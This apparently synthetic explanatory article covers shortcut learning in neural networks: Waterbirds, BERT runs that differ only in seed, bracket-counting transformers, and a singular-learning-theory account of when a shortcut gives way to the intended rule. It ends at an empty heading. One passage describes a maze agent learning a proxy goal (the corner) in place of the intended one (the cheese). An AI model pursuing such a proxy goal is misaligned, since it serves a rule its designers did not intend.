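# Shortcuts and proxy goals learned early in neural network training, and when training leaves them

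## What a shortcut is, and the three questions it raises

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a training task with an easy rule that works on nearly all training examples, instead of the rule their designers intended. A network that uses the easy rule can pass every routine test and then fail when circumstances change. Some networks learn the easy rule early and later switch to the intended one, while others never switch. Why they differ and what makes a network switch are still open questions.

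The standard example of a shortcut comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), in which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a classifier to tell water birds from land birds. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, placing 95 percent of the water birds against an ocean or a lake and 95 percent of the land birds against a forest. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed a water bird on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95 percent of the training images right.

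After 300 passes through its training images of birds, a standard image-recognition network classified all of them correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3 percent on average, weighted to match the training set's mix of backgrounds, but 60.0 percent on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass, the average was still 93.8 percent, but accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7 percent.

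The single-pass figure suggests that the network has learned the background and little else, but doesn't quite prove it. Roughly three quarters of the training images are land birds, so a network that leaned towards the more common answer would also do badly on water birds in a forest. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reports a more direct check on the same dataset. Early in training, the network's output for the background alone is nearly the same as for the full image, while its output for the bird alone is very different.

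### The basic terms

A feature is any property of the input that a network can compute and use, such as the shape of a beak or the colour of the lower half of the picture. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the correct answers. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy. The network gives each possible label a probability, and the loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right label. The loss is 0.01 if that probability is 99 percent, 0.69 if it is 50 percent, as in an even guess between two labels, and 4.6 if it is 1 percent.

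Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it takes a small random batch of examples, computes which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves every parameter a little in that direction. Under cross-entropy, an example the network already gets right with confidence contributes almost nothing to the next step.

Bayesian statistics describes learning without training steps. It starts from a prior, which gives every setting of the parameters a weight before any data arrive, and ends with a posterior, the weights after the data. Each example multiplies a setting's weight by the probability that setting gave the correct label. After n examples, the weight has been multiplied by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average cross-entropy. If two rules have almost the same L, these factors stay close until n is large, so the prior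 largely decides between the rules until then. SGD does not carry out this calculation, and researchers dispute how closely its results resemble the posterior.

The intended solution is the rule the designers want, which in the bird task is to classify by the bird. A shortcut is a simpler rule, such as classifying by the background, that agrees with the intended solution on all or nearly all training examples but fails elsewhere. A shortcut-breaking example is a training example on which the two rules give different answers, such as a gull in a forest. Other papers call these examples "bias-conflicting" or "minority groups", and call shortcuts "spurious features". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) usefully distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a fact about the data, from a shortcut, which appears only when a model bases its decisions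 on that correlation.

In an agent, a system that acts to earn reward, the counterpart of a shortcut is a proxy goal, which earns nearly full reward in training but differs from the intended goal. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and in almost every training maze the cheese lies in the corner. The agent may learn to head for the corner instead of the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an environment of this kind. Its "distinguishing levels", where the two goals require different behavior, correspond to the gull in the forest.

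Shortcuts cause problems under distribution shift, when the mix of examples a system meets later differs from the mix in training. Ordinary testing tends to miss them because developers usually split one pool of data at random into training and test sets, so both contain the same coincidences. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that average accuracy therefore stays high through model selection and final evaluation. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this matters for AI safety because two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their answers in different ways, so standard evaluation alone cannot give assurance about either.

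People first noticed the pattern in animals. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century for seeming to understand language, was reading his questioners' faces. Machine learning has a similar urban legend about a neural network and some tanks, and by 2011 researchers were documenting "dataset bias" in computer vision. Later classifiers failed to recognise cows at the beach because the cows in their training photographs stood on grass. A pneumonia detector learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the X-ray, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) called such cases shortcut learning. It attributed a network's preference for one rule over another to the combined effect of its architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser.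 It concluded that "DNNs [deep neural networks] always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem", but added that nobody yet understood well what makes a solution easy.

### Exact ties, near ties and clear gaps

Experiments differ widely in how much the training data favour the intended solution, and results from one situation do not necessarily apply to another.

In an exact tie, the training data contain no shortcut-breaking examples. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the other two corners. Either shape or location was enough to solve the task. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. Nothing in the training data marked the use of location as an error. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere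 in an image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the architecture determined whether the network could learn location instead of shape. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another exact tie, in which Shah and colleagues joined an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a car or truck, with both halves matching the label perfectly. Every network they trained based its predictions on the digit alone, and neither larger networks nor several standard remedies changed this.

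In a near tie, a small fraction ε of the training examples break the shortcut. For the birds ε is 0.05. The best rule that uses only the background gives probability 1 − ε to the label that matches it, and its average cross-entropy is

−(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) − ε ln ε.

At ε = 0.05 this comes to about 0.20, and at ε = 0.005 to about 0.03. A rule that identifies the bird perfectly has a loss near zero, so these figures are also the loss gap, the amount by which the shortcut's average loss exceeds that of the intended solution. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that colour nearly always matched the digit, then tested networks on images where colour was unrelated to the digit. Accuracy dropped sharply as fewer training images broke the shortcut. It was 77.6 percent when 5 percent of them did, 62.3 at 2 percent, 50.3 at 1 percent and 35.3 at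 half a percent. A network trained on digits with unrelated colours scored 96.4 percent.

A loss gap is clear when the shortcut misleads so often that relying on it raises the loss substantially. At ε = 0.25 the gap is 0.56, not far below the 0.69 of blind guessing. The definitions set no sharp border between a clear gap and a near tie, but training times suggest there may be one. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found that the strength of the correlation made little difference to how long a network took to learn the intended feature, up to a threshold beyond which the time rose abruptly.

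Memorisation complicates the scheme. The bird network eventually classified all 56 training images of water birds on land correctly but still did poorly on new ones. A network can follow the background in general and memorise the exceptions one by one. This fits the training set as well as the intended solution does, so the training loss no longer favours the intended solution even slightly. Sagawa and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried a method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group. When networks judged hair colour from celebrity photographs, with gender as the shortcut, ordinary training and the new method both reached 41.1 percent accuracy on the worst group. Every group's training loss was already close to zero, so the method had almost no loss left to reduce. It helped only when they regularised heavily or stopped training early.

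### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three claims: that networks learn shortcuts first, that they do so because shortcuts are less complex, and that they may then keep relying on them as training continues. Any one of these could be true without the others.

The claim about order is the easiest to check. It requires recording the loss throughout training, separately for shortcut-breaking examples and for the rest. Nam and colleagues did this on the coloured digits. The loss on ordinary examples dropped quickly to zero, while the loss on shortcut-breaking ones first rose and began to fall only after that. They then swapped the roles, training the network to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut. The pattern vanished and accuracy was 99.97 percent. So a network learns a misleading correlation first only if it is easier to learn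 than the intended feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model of training, when the shortcut's signal, discounted for the examples on which it misleads, is stronger than the intended feature's.

Qiu and colleagues found the main exception to this common order. When they built both features as "staircase" functions, in which learning the simple parts helps with the harder ones, the network learned the two features at the same time. Correction methods that rely on an early phase when the network learns only the shortcut can fail completely in such cases.

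To show that low complexity is the cause, an experiment has to vary complexity while holding the correlation fixed, and it has to measure complexity independently of learning speed. Otherwise "networks learn the simpler rule first" is true by definition. The remark by Geirhos and colleagues about the easiest solution is open to this objection. Candidate measures include description length (the number of bits needed to state a rule) and the local learning coefficient, which comes from the geometry of the loss around a solution. These measures may give different results. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several notions of simplicity in current use that are not equivalent.

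Qiu and colleagues found that simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the intended feature for longer. They used parity functions, which depend on whether a count over d inputs is odd or even and get harder as d grows. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) estimated how many bits are needed to encode each candidate rule and used these estimates to predict the amount of data at which the preferred rule would change. They found that networks' use of features changed as predicted.

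Researchers have also proposed explanations other than complexity. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, showed a network images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape partly predicted the label. When the circle was much larger, the network relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even though the square's colour was the better predictor. Hermann and colleagues use the term availability for how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. Size in pixels affects availability, but it is not complexity in any obvious sense. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that the underlying bias is towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns merely happen to be common.

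The hardest case for the complexity claim is in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020). The paper reduced the task to two numbers, one that always equals the label and one that usually matches it. The intended rule, to use only the first number, is perfectly accurate and as simple as a rule can be. Gradient descent still put weight on the unreliable number for as long as it was run, so low complexity cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning, though it may well be one.

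Whether training stays on a shortcut is a question about long runs, and the answer depends on what counts as leaving, because testing a model's behaviour and testing its internal representations can lead to opposite conclusions. Qiu and colleagues gave their networks an endless supply of fresh examples, and even when the shortcut was right 99 percent of the time, the networks ended up computing the intended function perfectly. Yet the shortcut feature could still be read from their internal activity. Conversely, in the exact tie between digits and vehicles, where predictions ignored the vehicle, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that features sensitive to the vehicle can still be found in the network.

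"Eventually" can also mean a very long time. In the two-number task of Nagarajan and colleagues, the shortcut's share of the decision shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving that share requires squaring the training time. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes an opposing effect, in which most examples stop contributing to the gradient once the shortcut has made them easy, so the few examples that break the shortcut make up a larger share of the gradient.

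A network that still relies on a shortcut when training ends may have seen too few examples where the shortcut fails, or it may have seen enough of them but trained for too few steps. The final model looks much the same in either case, so an experimenter has to increase the amount of data and the number of training steps separately to find the cause.

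## Evidence from repeated training runs: equal scores, different behaviour

An experimenter can test how far the training data determine which rule a network learns by training it again from scratch with a different random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Runs that differ only in their seeds have the same data, architecture and candidate rules. If two such runs get the same score on ordinary tests but behave differently on other inputs, we can't tell from the score which rule each network learned.

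D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, ran this check on image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and hospital records. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from the more familiar failure in which a shortcut improves the score. For example, surgeons' ink marks on photographs of skin lesions reflect a doctor's judgement, so any classifier that predicts well on such photographs will use them, and retraining will bring the defect back. When a pipeline is underspecified, a model without the defect would have scored just as well, and retraining can produce a different defect each time.

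D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits them exactly as well as a β of 0.4 with a D of 5, and neither pair is obviously simpler. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, they found that the starting value of D determined which pair they got, and that the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude.

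For the neural networks, they retrained each pipeline many times, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the ordinary scores barely moved. They then applied stress tests, each of which probes a specific behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Two of these measured how much BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words in large amounts of text, relied on gender stereotypes. One checked whether BERT rated "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and whether such gaps across professions correlated with the real share of women in each.

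| Task and model | Runs | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| The same, with a larger pretrained model | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
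| Rating the similarity of sentences, BERT | 100 | Correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with women's share of each profession 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to, BERT | 100 | 96.0 to 96.5% correct | Correlation with women's share of each profession 0.26 to 0.51 |

A run's ordinary score poorly predicted its stress-test result. In the two BERT tasks, the rank correlations between accuracy and reliance on gender were 0.21 and 0.08, so choosing the most accurate run would not have selected the least stereotyped one.

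The hospital model gives the clearest sign that a network can score equally well with or without a shortcut. It predicts acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. The concern was that it relied on hospital routine, such as the hour at which staff ordered a blood test, as well as on the patient's physiology. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three types of network. When they shifted the recorded times of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts in different versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions about different patients or at different times. In a preliminary test, a model trained without any time stamps scored just as well on ordinary data, so the network did not need the time of day, even though it used it to an extent that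 varied with the seed.

Some of the spread in studies like this is measurement noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs each of fine-tuning (further training on a new task) for a smaller and a larger pretrained BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. D'Amour and colleagues also checked for noise. Their skin-condition classifiers seemed to differ systematically on one of the skin types that varied most between runs, but the variation on another was about what chance would produce. The pixelated photographs and the gender correlations are much stronger evidence.

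### One hundred copies of BERT

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had examined one shortcut in more depth in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Their task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. In the standard training set, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually does follow from it, so a model can learn to answer yes whenever the words overlap. This rule fails on easy cases. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

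McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained parameters, varying only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the ordinary test, and pairs of runs gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent on sentences with subject and object swapped, and from 4 to 76 percent on sentences with an added prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors". Noise in the test set cannot explain gaps that large.

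This was at most a near tie, because the training data still contained examples that break the shortcut. The ordinary test set also contained some, and all 100 runs got some of the same ones wrong.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the loss has many local minima, settings from which every small change makes the loss worse, and that these are "equally attractive" to the network, which would make the choice among them arbitrary. Their results suggest that some minima are more attractive than others. The average run scored 19 percent on the swapped sentences, where guessing would score 50, and no run scored above 4 percent on passive sentences ("The student was stopped by the doctor"). So the runs strongly favoured word overlap, though how far each one departed from it depended on the seed. A theory of shortcuts has to explain both the shared preference and the variation between runs.

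Later work on the same 100 models suggests that they differ in kind as well as in degree. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that handled word order relatively well and the runs that ignored it lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

### An exact tie between two rules for brackets

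It is hard to tell how closely two rules' scores match on natural text. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made the scores exactly equal. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. One rule is to count, accepting any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones. A stricter rule is to check nesting, which also requires that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. The string ")(" passes the count but fails the nesting check. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of training, so both rules were right on every training example, and then used the omitted strings to see which rule each network had learned.

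They trained 270 networks with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer (units that select which earlier symbols to draw on), and one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They trained each combination 15 times, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. All 270 networks scored at least 99 percent on ordinary examples. On the omitted strings, 66 networks always followed the counting rule, while 28 agreed with the nesting rule at least 90 percent of the time. Many of the rest fell in between. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could shift agreement with the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

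A third group, made up of eighteen one-layer networks, judged the omitted strings by their first bracket alone. That rule gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so these networks could not have been using it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, a network can appear by every ordinary measure to have abandoned a shortcut and still use it in new situations.

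The architecture mattered at least as much as the seed. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Weight decay, which one might expect to favour the simpler rule, pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting and networks with two layers towards nesting. Li and colleagues conclude that "*which* rule is simplest depends on hyperparameters", the settings an experimenter chooses before training. This is hard to reconcile with any account that ranks rules by a fixed measure of simplicity, such as the length of a description in English. It is consistent with measures of how complex a rule is for a particular network, although those are harder to check.

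### What disagreement between seeds implies

If complexity alone decided between two rules that score equally well, two runs with the same data and architecture should learn the same rule, since each rule's complexity is the same in both runs. When the runs learn different rules, either the rules are too close in complexity for one to have a decisive advantage, or chance events during training decided the outcome, or both.

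For near-equal complexity to be the explanation, the match would have to be very close. The Bayesian formula for the odds between two equally good solutions multiplies the difference in their local learning coefficients (LLCs) by the logarithm of the number of examples. The bracket networks had 200,000 distinct training examples, so a difference of one unit would give odds of roughly 200,000 to one, ignoring smaller terms. In principle, the LLC of a three-layer network with 153,000 parameters could be anything up to half that number, so it would be quite a coincidence if two unrelated algorithms had LLCs within a fraction of a unit of each other. Either they did, or the runs were not behaving like draws from the posterior on that many examples. This somewhat favours chance in the training path as the explanation, but only for someone who already accepts the formula as a description of training.

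*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum and its sister sites, argues that if path dependence is low, one can predict the trained model from priors and data without knowing the details of training. If it is high, one has to know what the network learned early, because those features can make later ones unnecessary. The essay lists two signs of high path dependence: variation between seeds and a few distinct clusters of outcomes. Both signs appear in the BERT runs and in the bracket networks.

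For chance early in training to matter at the end, the network has to stay where it lands. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long that could last in an idealised case. Two separate regions have exactly the same minimal loss, with a barrier of height h between them, and training is a smooth downhill motion with random noise of strength ε. When the noise is weak, the average time to cross grows roughly as

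e^(h/ε) · ε^(λ − d/2),

where λ is the learning coefficient of the starting region and d the number of parameters. Halving the noise squares the exponential factor, so a modest barrier can hold a network for longer than anyone would train it. A smaller λ lengthens the stay further, which means that simple solutions are harder to leave as well as favoured in the long run. Real SGD has noise that changes from place to place, and Wang and Zhu say that extending the formula to it would take further work. They also point out that two regions with equal loss may compute the same function, so someone has to check separately that the behaviour differs.

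Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than it looks. In the exact tie between digits and vehicles, every network relied on the digit, and all the one-layer bracket networks with weight decay learned to count. A large complexity gap would produce this agreement, but so would a training process that always learns the same feature first, which then blocks the other. In the second case, a small change to the early steps might still reverse the result, and repeated runs could miss this because seeds sample only the variation that experimenters normally allow.

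### Choosing the winner by changing the data

Retraining with new seeds does not change how complex each solution is. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to change this complexity, as measured by the LLC, using the same bracket task. They start from the idea that a solution's LLC depends on the training data as well as on the rule. The LLC is low when many changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, and adding examples that are sensitive to those changes raises it. According to the theory, when two solutions fit the training data equally well, raising the LLC of one should make training more likely to produce the other.

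They took 30 trained networks, some that counted brackets and some that checked nesting, and estimated how much giving each training example extra weight would raise the LLC of each kind of solution. Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have opening and closing counts that differ by two, and the running count of closing brackets is higher for much of the string. By these estimates, adding almost-nested strings would raise the LLC of nesting solutions, and adding almost-equal strings would raise the LLC of counting solutions. Because both rules reject both types, both rules would still fit the data equally well with these strings added.

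Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each version of the data and tested them on the omitted strings. On the original data, average agreement with the nesting rule was 31.0 percent. With extra almost-nested strings, it dropped to 0.4 percent, and all 100 networks learned to count. With extra almost-equal strings, it rose to 49.7 percent. This matters for steering models away from shortcuts because the added strings substantially changed which rule the networks learned, even though none of them contradicted the shortcut.

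The explanation is less certain than the effect. When Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs directly, they found that the almost-nested strings had worked as planned, making nesting solutions more complex and barely changing the counting ones. The almost-equal strings were meant to make counting solutions more complex, but they lowered the LLC of both kinds of solution. They lowered it much more for nesting, so the gap still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes of this size.

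Ordinary gradient descent could also produce both shifts, which would be a simpler explanation that doesn't involve the posterior. An almost-nested string breaks the nesting rule only at the very end, where a half-trained nesting network could easily fail to detect it. The resulting errors would push training towards counting. A half-trained counter would in turn make errors on strings whose counts differ by two, while the nesting check is easy when closing brackets outnumber opening ones for half the string. Wang and Murfet present their result as evidence that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, but it does not rule out this alternative.

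### Why a particular solution won

None of these experiments explains why a given run ended with the rule it did. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as a way to detect underspecification, and they expect it to understate the problem because it mostly varies seeds. McCoy and colleagues did not measure the complexity of word overlap or of syntax, so their idea that the minima are equally attractive remains a conjecture.

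Inspecting a trained network's internals helps predict its behaviour more than explain it. Li and colleagues found attention heads that track whether a bracket has closed too early. Among networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head on ordinary data rejected most of the omitted strings. But when Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, networks with the more common type of head often followed the nesting rule better than before, so in those cases the heads were hindering the rule rather than carrying it out.

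A more direct approach, proposed in the essay on path dependence, is to pause training partway and test whether the half-trained model predicts the final one. In the bracket task the answer is unlikely to be simple, because the networks that ended up with the nesting rule often did so long after they had fit the training data, when the two rules gave nearly the same loss.

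## The Bayesian account: a simpler, less accurate solution can win until there is enough data

Bayesian statistics has a rule for when a simpler but less accurate solution should beat a more accurate one. The rule comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Under this rule, whether a shortcut beats the intended solution depends mainly on how much the two differ in loss and complexity, and on the number of training examples.

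### The weight of a region of parameters

Most small changes to a network's parameters barely affect its behaviour, so a solution occupies a region of parameter space, not a single point. To compare two solutions, one adds up the posterior weight in each region. Since n examples multiply the weight of a setting w by e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is its average loss, the total for a region U is

Z(U) = ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over all w in U,

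where φ is the prior. Dividing Z(U) by the same integral over the whole parameter space gives the region's share of the posterior. The region's free energy is F(U) = −log Z(U), with natural logarithms here and below. A lower free energy means more weight, and the odds of region U against region V are e^(F(V) − F(U)).

A region can have a large total because its best setting fits the data extremely well, or because many of its settings fit fairly well. A shortcut's best setting fits worse than that of the more accurate solution, but the shortcut can still have the larger total if many more of its settings fit fairly well.

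### Complexity as a shrinking volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how plentiful good parameter settings are around a solution. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², the settings with a loss of at most ε lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. The LLC is the exponent of ε, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. The solution for w⁴ is simpler in the sense that its interval shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

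Wang and Murfet describe the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter with half the excess loss, once the excess loss is small. Each halving takes half a bit when the loss is w² and a quarter of a bit when it is w⁴.

With more parameters, the intervals become volumes. If the loss rises quadratically in each of d directions, the LLC is d/2, so each parameter that has to take a particular value adds 1/2. Parameters that don't affect the loss add nothing. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of the loss a²b², which is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the settings with zero loss form a cross. The area of the settings with loss below ε shrinks as ε^(1/2), apart from a factor of log(1/ε), so the LLC is 1/2 even though the model has two parameters. Such crossings are among the "singularities" in the theory's name, and they are one reason why counting parameters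 overstates a neural network's complexity.

These volumes matter to the posterior because the factor e^(−nL) acts like a tolerance of about 1/n. Settings whose loss is within 1/n of the region's lowest get a similar weight to the best setting, and those with much higher loss get almost none. The weight of a region is therefore roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−LLC), where L now stands for the lowest loss in the region. In the one-parameter example with a flat prior, the weights are the integral of e^(−nw²), which is about 1.77/n^(1/2), and the integral of e^(−nw⁴), which is about 1.81/n^(1/4). After 10,000 examples, the flatter solution, w⁴, has about ten times the weight of the other, even though their best settings fit equally well and the prior favoured neither.

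### The free energy formula

Minus the logarithm of that weight is Watanabe's approximation,

F ≈ nL + LLC · log n.

The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes complexity. The first grows much faster, because between a thousand and a million examples n increases a thousandfold while log n only doubles.

The approximation drops two terms. One is −(m − 1) log log n, where the multiplicity m reflects extra logarithmic factors such as the one for a²b², where m is 2. The other includes the effect of the prior and stays about the same size as n grows.

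Levine's version of the theorem assumes that some setting of the model reproduces the true distribution exactly. In a near tie, no setting in the shortcut's region does this, but the expansion in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) also covers models that cannot represent the true distribution. The LLC also depends on the model and on the unknown distribution of the data, as *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes, so a rule has no fixed LLC.

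### When the better solution takes over

Subtracting the shortcut's free energy from that of the intended solution gives the logarithm of the odds in the shortcut's favour:

log odds = (complexity gap) · log n − (loss gap) · n.

The shortcut is ahead while this is positive. The odds are even when

n / log n = (complexity gap) / (loss gap),

and the n that solves this equation is the critical sample size. Beyond it the intended solution has more weight.

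This table applies the formula to the bird example from the first section. Nobody has measured the complexity gap for that task, so the gaps of 10 and 100 are invented. The table also holds them fixed, although real gaps would change with the data.

| Share of examples that break the shortcut | Loss gap | Critical sample size, complexity gap 10 | Critical sample size, complexity gap 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
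| 25% | 0.56 | 77 | 1,270 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 285 | 4,200 |
| 0.5% | 0.031 | 2,480 | 33,000 |

These totals include all examples, most of which do not distinguish the two rules. It is a separate question, to be answered by experiment, how many shortcut-breaking examples a real network needs.

The shift from the shortcut to the more accurate solution is abrupt. With 5 percent of examples breaking the shortcut and a complexity gap of 10, the two solutions are equally probable at 285 examples, but at 315 the odds are more than a hundred to one against the shortcut. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains that such shifts resemble phase transitions in physics because the phase with the lowest free energy accounts for nearly all of the posterior, and every other phase contributes exponentially little.

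*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction on a network small enough to calculate the LLCs exactly. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, and has to reconstruct them after compressing them into two dimensions. One solution represents five of the inputs, arranged as a regular pentagon, and ignores the sixth. A more accurate solution represents all six, arranged as a hexagon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is 1.5 higher because representing the sixth input fixes three more parameters, each of which adds 0.5.

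Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets at each size, they saw the switch between 600 and 700, in good agreement with the prediction. The simple formula alone is less accurate, giving about 445 with the published losses and LLCs. Their version also includes a constant for each phase, which may account for the difference. Ignoring one input in six is a clear case of a simpler, less accurate solution that the posterior favors until there is enough data, though it isn't quite a shortcut in the sense of the bird task.

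### More data of the same kind

When two solutions have exactly the same loss, only the complexity term remains. Apart from logarithmic and constant factors, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are then n raised to the power of the complexity gap, so they grow without limit as n increases. With a gap of 1, a hundred times as much data makes the odds a hundred times as large. With a gap of 10, doubling the data multiplies them by about a thousand.

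*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) gives a simple example in which a worker tries to explain her stalled career with two numbers between 0 and 1, one for her ability and one for her circumstances. Two explanations fit the evidence perfectly. In the first, her ability is zero and her circumstances can take any value. In the second, her ability and her circumstances both equal one particular value at which they cancel out. In a plot of ability against circumstances, the first explanation is a line and the second is a point.

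After n observations, the settings that still fit well form a strip of width about n^(−1/2) around the line and a disc of radius about n^(−1/2) around the point. The strip's area shrinks as n^(−1/2) and the disc's as 1/n, so the LLCs are 1/2 and 1. The odds that the worker blames herself therefore grow as the square root of n. A prior that favoured the other explanation by a thousand to one would be outweighed after about a million observations.

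Nothing the worker observes is evidence against the explanation that her circumstances are to blame. Her observations increasingly favour self-blame only because it requires one coincidence, while blaming her circumstances requires two. The same reasoning applies to the network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position. If the position-based solution has the lower LLC, more pictures with stars in the usual corners will strengthen the shortcut, so an engineer who responds to a failure by collecting more data from the same source could make the failure worse.

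This growth requires the two solutions to agree on every example, not just to have the same average loss. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) analyses solutions that tie on average but make different predictions. Which one wins then depends on the particular sample, because their total losses on it differ by chance. Suppose two rules each fail on a different 1 percent of examples and otherwise give the right label a probability of 99 percent. Over 10,000 examples, their total losses typically differ by about 65 through chance alone. The complexity term is only 9.2 per unit of complexity gap, so chance matters more when the gap is small.

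When a shortcut has only slightly higher loss than the accurate solution, more data at first favors the shortcut, just as it would if their losses were equal. The log odds for the shortcut rise until n equals the complexity gap divided by the loss gap, then fall. If half a percent of examples break the shortcut and the complexity gap is 10, the odds peak at about 320 examples and return to even at about 2,480. Someone who tried 100, 200 and then 300 examples would see the shortcut gain each time, and might reasonably conclude that more data was making things worse. So a trend over a narrow range of dataset sizes can't show whether more data will eventually favor the accurate solution.

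If the loss gap is large relative to the complexity gap, the shortcut may never lead. The ratio n / log n is never below about 2.7, so the equation has no solution when the complexity gap is less than about 2.7 times the loss gap. However, this case only concerns sample sizes far too small for the approximation to be reliable.

### Why a correct training objective is not enough

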